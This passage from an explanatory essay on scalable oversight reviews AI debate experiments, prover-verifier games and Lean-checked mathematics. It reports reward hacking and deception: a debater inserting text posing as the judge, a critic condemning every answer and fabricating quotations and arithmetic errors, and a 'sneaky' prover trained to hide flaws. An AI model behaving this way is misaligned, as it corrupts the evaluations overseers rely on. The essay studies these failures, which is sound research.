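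Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models were similarly unstable, and the largest took four days to complete 120 training steps. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50% every time, even though it had been given the passage.

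Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled on strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or were uninformative. The measurements support only the second description, because the prover hardly changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou also attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. This is hard to establish given the limitations they list, which include small models, shallow debates, noisy verdicts and no supervision of how the prover split its claims.

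The experiment therefore tests one implementation without testing the theorem's conditions. The sub-claims were often not valid parts of an argument, so there was rarely an argument whose stability could be assessed, and the estimator never came close to a best response. In the protocol, Alice gains exactly what Bob loses, and she does so by naming the direction of his error, whereas this estimator learned from labels for individual sub-claims. No debate contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol. The results do show that its incentives can fail to produce any learning. The theorem does not address this possibility because it describes only where successful training would end.

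### What the judge learns

Even if training succeeded, a judge who read the debate about F would find no explanation of why F is false. Bob puts F at 0% and each of the four claims at 75%. The judge then checks one claim and finds it true three times in four, so the only evidence the judge has examined usually favors Alice.

The judge can trust the outcome because the rewards make lying a losing strategy on average across many debates, though they don't guarantee a correct verdict in any single one. Bob's probabilities show the judge how much doubt each step deserves, as far as Alice can tell. They don't explain what is wrong with a step, and they may not reflect how Bob reached his own view of F.

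## What judges catch in experiments

Theorems about debate mostly assume that the judge will make the final decision correctly. Researchers have tested this assumption with human judges and with weaker language models. The results vary a lot, partly because in some experiments the judges had not seen a text that would have settled the question, while in others they had all the evidence but lacked the skill to use it.

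### Judges who have not read the story

In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who had not read the story chose the right answer in 84% of the debates between people, compared with 74% of the consultancies. The stories came from the QuALITY dataset, where people with unlimited reading time get 89% of the hard questions right, so debate brought the judges fairly close to that level. But when judges were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

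Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with a debate and 80% with a consultant. They rated the AI debaters much lower than the human ones for engaging with their opponent's arguments. The AI consultants were also bad at defending wrong answers, which made it easier for judges to tell when they were doing so.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for language-model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Judges did better still when both debaters were made more persuasive, which is encouraging because training would also make debaters more persuasive.

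As in the earlier experiment, Khan and colleagues used software to verify the debaters' quotations. This check is unusually easy because software can compare the words without understanding the story, and the debaters' arguments can't cause it to make a mistake.

A quotation can also come close to settling a question about a story. Suppose the question is whether a captain knew his ship was damaged, and one debater quotes the line "He read the engineer's report and put it in a drawer." The judge needs only ordinary reading ability to see why this matters. If the next line says the report was about another ship, the opponent can quote that too. But a verified quotation from a mathematical proof shows only that the proof contains that line, and the judge still has to decide whether the line follows from the previous one.

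These experiments may therefore test finding evidence more than checking arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can also read the passage.

### Judges who cannot solve the problem

Elasky and colleagues withheld no information from the judge. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why, and both could then reply. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than assigning the consultant a side,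 because the proposer never had to defend an answer it had judged wrong.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 61% of solutions were right, a judge who accepted all of them would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100. The table gives the scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers that adds competition mathematics.

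| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
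| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On the grid puzzles and with the stronger Qwen pair on code, debate helped a great deal, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input that would make the program fail or an example grid that broke the proposed rule. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error to avoid in training, since a model rewarded for them will learn to produce more. The later replies made almost no difference. In these three pairings, the judge gave the same verdict without them in at least 94% of cases.

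Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate stops helping when the judge falls below a certain level of ability. They place Qwen3-4B below that level on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss-20B below it on code. These judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts on code when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. When the weak judges did check, they made basic arithmetic mistakes.

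It is hard to say where this level lies. Working alone, gpt-oss-20B solves 59% of the programming problems, yet debates about them did not help it. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the grid puzzles, but debate raised its score by 14 points. The original paper found that a judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict which pairs would benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the pairs that failed the critic had almost no such advantage. But the judges in those pairs were also the ones that stopped checking, so the experiment cannot show which problem mattered more.

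The benefit of debate also looks smaller in the mathematics results. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the score was 75.0 when the judge saw only the solution, 68.2 with consultancy and 74.6 with debate. The researchers count the difference between consultancy and debate as an improvement, but the consultant had persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions, and the critic did little more than reverse that effect.

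Even where debate helped, the judge may have been following the critic. On code and grid puzzles, the judge scored within three points of the critic. As judge, Qwen3.5-35B recognized about 88% of the cases it should have when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder questions, so some of this drop would have happened anyway. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view. Transcripts of the code debates show that the judge usually worked through the problem itself, but a judge can do that and still be led to the critic's answer.

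A judge who follows the critic is only as reliable as the critic. In these experiments the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained it to win. One commenter on the later post objected that this was a grader with extra machinery, not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favored debate because it penalizes judges who agree too often. Debate still improved plain accuracy over consultancy, by about 11 points on the grid puzzles, 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair on code, and between 2.5 and 5 points for the two pairs that improved on mathematics. The effect on mathematics is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

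A weak judge may do better if the experts settle the question between themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges on difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. After a debate, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds, this rose to 62.1%. In a comparison across judges, this format helped the weakest ones most, by 6.3 points on average, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. But the judges accepted at least 99.5% of the answers the two models agreed on, so they contributed very little. Always siding with the better model would have given 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and they warn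 that the models may agree on a wrong answer. No opponent would then point out the error to the judge.

### People with mistaken beliefs

A human judge may know something about a subject and still start from a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with different views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Consultants also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not the judges were right.

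Carro and colleagues recruited judges so that roughly half began with a false general belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which fits a group of 92 people with 38 right before and 53 right after. With two options, 57.6% is still not far above guessing. The consultancy group appears to have had about 80 members and ended at 48.8%. A nine-point difference between groups this small could be due to chance. Better evidence for debate is that judges corrected significantly more wrong answers than they abandoned right ones.

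The researchers also tested whether a debate corrects a broader misconception or only the claim under discussion. A judge who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might read a debate about American policy toward them in the 1970s. The researchers would then ask a different question, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Judges answered 50.6% of the original questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the new questions correctly afterwards.

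Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because judges did about as well on new questions as on the ones they had just read a debate about. But the result on the new questions was not reliably better than chance. The true difference in post-debate accuracy between the two kinds of question could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the evidence is compatible with the benefit carrying over fully or not at all.

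A developer might get more accurate verdicts from such judges by using only the confident ones or by combining them. Among judges who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the pool. When the researchers combined the verdicts of small groups, giving more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy beyond the gain from reading it.

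Language models were less consistent judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when the researchers told it to start from a false general belief, and slightly more accurate when they gave it a true one.

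The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. This may be due less to the difference between people and models than to what each already knew. Most of the models had probably seen the facts in training and began with high accuracy, so a debate gave them little new information and one well-argued case for a falsehood. As Carro and colleagues suggest, debate may help most when it supplies something the judge lacks.

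### Training debaters against a judge

Most of these debaters had not been trained to persuade the judge they faced. Such training may lead to judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with those of an experiment from July 2026. In that experiment, a proposer solved competition mathematics problems, a critic attacked its solutions, and a weaker model acted as judge, accepting or rejecting them. The proposer and critic were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The proposer solved more problems as training continued. It did better than a proposer trained without a critic, but not as well as one trained directly on the correct answers.

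Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer of the two debate formats, they worsened sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer debates, it first called a solution correct, then declared it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly. These results come from a single random seed, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

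Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained debaters on mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticized it. A weaker Gemini model, which the researchers did not train, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which Alice tried to convince the same judge without an opponent.

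Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, the relationship between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but keeping this accuracy may be more useful than reaching it, because developers who have no correct answers to compare with would not know when to stop training.

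The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long texts. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But the limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

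In a separate test, Bob improved only slowly even when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. He learned to classify the solutions accurately when they trained him to do that himself, so convincing the judge was much harder for him to learn than telling which solutions were right.

### Better solutions from worse verdicts

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse because training depends on how the judge treats solutions relative to one another. In the July experiment, the proposer attempted each problem eight times, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If the critic makes the judge harsher toward all eight, the correct attempts can still earn above-average rewards.

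The numbers in this table are invented, and they assume that 70% of the solutions are correct.

| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Advantage of being correct | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 81% |
| Critic condemns everything | 30% | 5% | 25 points | about 50% |
| Proposer charms the judge | 98% | 95% | 3 points | about 70% |

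When the critic harshly criticizes every solution, the judge is right only half the time, but it is still six times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so the proposer has a good reason to solve the problem. When there is no critic and the proposer has learned how to persuade the judge, the judge accepts nearly every solution. More of its verdicts are then right, because most solutions are correct, but the proposer gains almost nothing by solving the problem and may gain more from a new trick. The harsh critic also becomes useless if the judge starts rejecting everything, because all attempts then get the same reward.

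Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. When they also told Bob to mislead the judge, he invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed him. The verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Even without that instruction, Bob often made up quotations from her solution, which the software in the reading experiments would have caught.

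Whether bad verdicts matter depends on what the developer wants from the debate. Rejecting some correct solutions may be acceptable if the developer only needs a better proposer and plans to use its answers without a debate, but not if someone relies on the verdict to decide whether a particular answer is right.

Several differences in design could explain why the judge performed well in one experiment but not in the other. The critic spoke last in both, so that alone cannot be the reason. The length of the critiques is a more plausible explanation. The July experiment allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues saw a similar failure when they removed their own length limit.

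The difficulty of the problems may also matter. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in the July experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic rewarded for rejections then has few real errors to find and can win mainly by attacking correct solutions. In the Google DeepMind experiment, more than a quarter of Alice's answers were wrong even at her best, so Bob could often win by pointing to a real mistake. The experiments also used different models and training methods, and neither isolates the effect of any single difference except the word limit.

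### Whether longer debates help

In a July 2026 study, the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with a method that needs less compute. For each question, it had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then worked out how often the solution that did best with the judge would be correct. Choosing from more attempts imitates the effect of training, because both favor whatever the judge rewards.

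On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding rebuttals raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on grid puzzles, but they lowered accuracy on proofs written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. To test whether the gains came only from generating more text, the researchers gave the proposer extra room to think. The extra text did not explain the gains on programming and grid puzzles, but on the proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate.

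The three projects suggest that extra rounds help most when the judge does little checking of its own. The Arcadia judge had to answer immediately, in a single token, and benefited from rebuttals on two of the three tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped their weakened judge but not the ordinary one. Elasky and colleagues' judges could reason at length, and those that benefited from a critic gained nothing more from the replies.

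The projects disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from choosing the critic's best arguments as well as the proposer's, whereas Kenton and colleagues report that debates with untrained critics did no better than having no critic. Arcadia's study covered only 28 questions and may not have put enough pressure on the proposer for a better critic to matter. Full training can also teach a model tricks that work on many questions, such as posing as the judge. Choosing the best arguments, Arcadia's substitute for training, cannot reproduce this because it treats each question separately.

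### Flaws that someone could point to

In all of these tasks, a short piece of evidence could expose a wrong answer, such as a line from the story, an input that makes a program fail, an example grid that breaks a rule or a mistake in a calculation. The debaters did not always find this evidence, and the judges did not always understand it. None of the experiments used an argument so long that debaters could not have found the error even if they knew the conclusion was false.

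Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were difficult because of unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem does not directly apply to their format. This is reasonable for short solutions, but the problem could arise in any format once a solution is too long for the critic to search. Guan and Hou's attempt to train a prover and an estimator did not include hidden flaws either.

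The scoring would also make such flaws hard to notice. The experimenters counted a verdict as correct if the judge picked the right answer or correctly accepted or rejected a solution. A judge who rejected a wrong solution because of an error the critic invented would still count as correct. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a solution with the correct final answer was supposed to win even if its reasoning was flawed.

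A direct test would need long arguments containing errors the experimenters knew about, and debaters who could tell that a conclusion was false but didn't have time to find the false step. The judge would see these arguments alongside equally long ones for true conclusions. An honest critic of a false argument could say only that something in it must be wrong, and the critics in the July experiment had learned to say much the same about correct solutions.

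## Training models to write solutions that can be checked

A developer can also train a model to write solutions in which a weak reader will notice any mistake. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024 with a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and others had proposed in 2021. The game has a strong prover and a much weaker verifier, with no opponent.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, first showed what happens when a model isn't trained to write solutions that can be checked. OpenAI rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to word problems from school arithmetic. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as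 they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where a check is most useful.

### Two provers and a small verifier

The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and it is prompted to include a subtle flaw without pointing it out. The verifier is from the same model family but was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. It scores each solution to a problem without access to the correct answer.

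At the start of each round, the researchers train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so it learns to score the right one higher. They then train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Next, they add the prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

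An example problem in OpenAI's post asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. Suppose the prover makes the four attempts below, with invented scores that average 0.5. An attempt that scores below average gets a reward of −1 in either role. For an attempt that scores above average, the reward is its score minus the average if its answer suits the role, and the negative of that amount if it doesn't.

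| Attempt | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 45, clearly explained | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 45, after a page of repetition | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 36, clearly explained | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write like the first attempt and the sneaky prover like the third. The third attempt then goes into the verifier's training data, so the verifier is less likely to accept 5 × 9 = 36 in the next round. In OpenAI's example, the sneaky prover makes this multiplication error in round 1. By round 3, it writes that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are now right, but the solution uses the father's number for Shawna, which a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss.

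In the helpful role, the rambling correct attempt gets a lower reward than the convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to prioritize being convincing. They also tried giving the same large penalty to every solution whose answer didn't suit the prover's role. With that penalty, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool the verifier in later rounds. They suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

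### Results for the verifier and for people

The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate provers only to attack it, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4.

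Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result.

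They then collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 people, who again had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. This is good evidence that training against a small model can help people too, at least when they have to judge simple arithmetic quickly.

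The evidence on deliberate deception is much weaker. In the main study, people saw wrong solutions from the helpful prover but none from the sneaky one. Only an earlier pilot tested the sneaky prover's solutions, with ten people who had a minute for each. Their accuracy fell in later training rounds, but they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the fall. If training caused it, the same model weights became better at explaining solutions in the helpful role and at deceiving people in the sneaky role. The researchers suggest using the sneaky role to produce flawed solutions for training critics.

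Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about the game, assuming that the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. A stable outcome is then one in which the helpful prover is always right and always believed, and the verifier never accepts a wrong solution. But the theorem doesn't limit the verifier's ability. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could meet these conditions by checking only the final answer and ignoring the reasoning. So the theorem doesn't explain why the solutions became easier to read. That probably depends on the verifier being too weak to judge answers without the explanation.

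### Why clearer solutions were less accurate

Training for legibility gave the prover only about half the accuracy gain it got from training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. One later summary of the results gives the prover's accuracy as about 60% with legibility training and about 80% with correctness training alone.

A likely reason is that the text had to help the model work out the answer as well as explain it to a reader, and what helps the model may confuse the reader. For example, trying a problem in three ways may help the model find a mistake, but it also makes the solution longer and harder to follow. The reward rule made this conflict worse by penalizing right answers that the verifier rated unconvincing. The helpful prover's accuracy also dropped toward the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky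 prover.

The developer could instead stop training for correctness early, while the solutions are still readable, but the researchers knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. They suggested using one model to find the answer by any method and another to turn the result into something a reader can check.

### One model to solve and another to translate

Kim and Lee (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it argued for a wrong answer, and it was given the correct one so that it could avoid it.

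Their theorem describes a stable outcome of this game, again with the verifier committing first. The faithful translator always gives the solver's answer. The verifier accepts the faithful translator's solution whenever that answer is correct, and rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. The solver doesn't have to be right every time, which is more realistic than requiring one model to be both correct and checkable on every problem.

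In the experiment, the solver and translator both started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's solutions and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Kim and Lee's version of the older single-prover game reached 22.3%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of translation. The prover in the older game had to write its final solution without working on the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. The translator's prompt included the solver's answer and an instruction to end on it. The translator kept that answer 99.8% of the time, so it could lose very little accuracy. Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people.

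In one of their examples, library users borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many they borrowed in total. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it still gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, but then wrote only "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps and ended with 126. Neither text showed the addition that decides between these answers. Kim and Lee say that the later translation gets straight to the point, and most readers can add 42 and 126. But a translator that learns to leave out steps its verifier can fill in may also leave out steps that a human reader needs.

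When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the theoretical game also rewards the translator for making the wrong answer as convincing as possible. In practice, Kim and Lee penalized the translator for wrong answers that the verifier found more convincing than average. But they penalized it more for a less convincing version, so it still gained nothing by making a wrong answer look doubtful.

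Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's work, which is a much weaker condition than matching the solver's reasoning. They prompt the translator to keep that reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. The translator could write the same tidy explanation whether the solver had guessed 168 or worked it out. The translation may therefore help a judge decide whether the answer is right, but it is poor evidence of how the solver reached it.

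Separating the solver from the translator has an advantage for anyone who also wants to study the solver's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's chain of thought to please a reader could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a translator, the developer can leave the solver's own text alone and inspect it in other ways, although that text may be hard to read and may not reveal the real reasons for the answer.

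### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof is the extreme case of writing for a weak verifier. In the formal language Lean, a small program checks whether each step follows from the rules. The program needs no mathematical insight, and persuasive writing can't affect the result. The judge doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to check that the formal statement matches what the author claims to have proved and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

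Suppose the model that drew up the conference schedule proves in Lean that no two sessions in the same room overlap. Even if the proof is valid, Lee may still be scheduled to speak in two rooms at once, because the statement doesn't mention speakers. Lean can't detect the omission because it has no access to what the organizer wanted.

Checking the statement can be much less work than checking the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to compare the formal claims with the informal ones has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The work was also divided in a way similar to the split between solver and translator. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company's system produced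 the mathematical arguments, while people helped write the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI warned that manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain errors. By late November, about 42% of the main results had been formalized, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

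OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Lean is good at catching such mistakes because a wrong sign usually makes a later step fail.

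Without such a check, mathematicians have to read the manuscripts, and many have found this difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

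Some of the Lean code proves less than a reader might assume. According to a Xena Project post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and the corollary is an achievement in itself. But someone who knew only that the paper came with a valid Lean proof could easily think that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

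A formal proof can also establish the right conclusion without supporting the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If Hansen is right, someone who only wants to know whether the problem has been solved can rely on the code. But a mathematician who wants to build on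 the paper's argument still has to check it, because the code doesn't verify that argument.

Experts may also disagree about whether a formal statement answers the original question. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the proof also establishes certain further properties. His objection would apply even if the code were entirely correct.

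Woit also reports that within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations. Translation usually goes the other way, from readable proofs to code. These explanations may help mathematicians learn from proofs that no person wrote, but Lean has checked only the code, so the explanations could contain errors.

Some of the October results still had neither a completed check nor a clear explanation in late November. One is a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result simplifies his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. If the proof later passes a formal check, he will have good reason to use the result but may still not know why it is true.

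### A clear solution or an opponent

Kirchner and colleagues compare their game to consultancy because the verifier sees one solution at a time. But the verifier has trained on many attempts to deceive it, an advantage that judges in consultancy usually lack. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge stayed the same, so Alice could keep using any trick she found. In a prover-verifier game, that trick would become training data for the next verifier.

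A prover-verifier game requires correct answers to the training problems, because the developer has to know which solutions are wrong. The developer then has to hope that the model will also write clearly on problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test this. Debate doesn't need known answers, because its rewards come from the judge's verdicts.

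A clear solution helps when the opponent doesn't know where the mistake is. In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 claims, Bob could only say that one of them was false. If Alice had to prove every claim in Lean, her proof of the false one would fail the computer's check, and nobody would need to know where to look. An ordinary written solution offers the same protection only if the reader can check every step, or if the argument is robust enough for random checks. A reader may also notice an error that the opponent missed, or one the opponent ignored because another objection seemed more likely to win.

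An opponent is more useful when each step looks right but the solution omits something or misreads the question. Someone with 45 seconds might check that 3 × 5 is 15 and 5 × 15 is 75, and accept 75 as the father's age. An opponent could expose the mistake just by quoting the words "three times as old as Aliya". Similarly, a summary can be easy to read and still omit the main point. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could see a model's criticisms.

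Debate could therefore be a good way to check formal statements. Lean would check the proof, and two debaters would argue about whether the theorem in the code is the one claimed in the paper. For Lech's conjecture, Bob could put the formal theorem next to Corollary 5.4, and a judge with some training in algebra could see that they match and that the conjecture is stronger. The dispute would be short even if the proof ran to hundreds of pages. The Yang–Mills dispute would be harder to settle, because the judge would need to understand which kinds of existence the problem allows, and why.

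## Whether a model can state the reasons behind its answer

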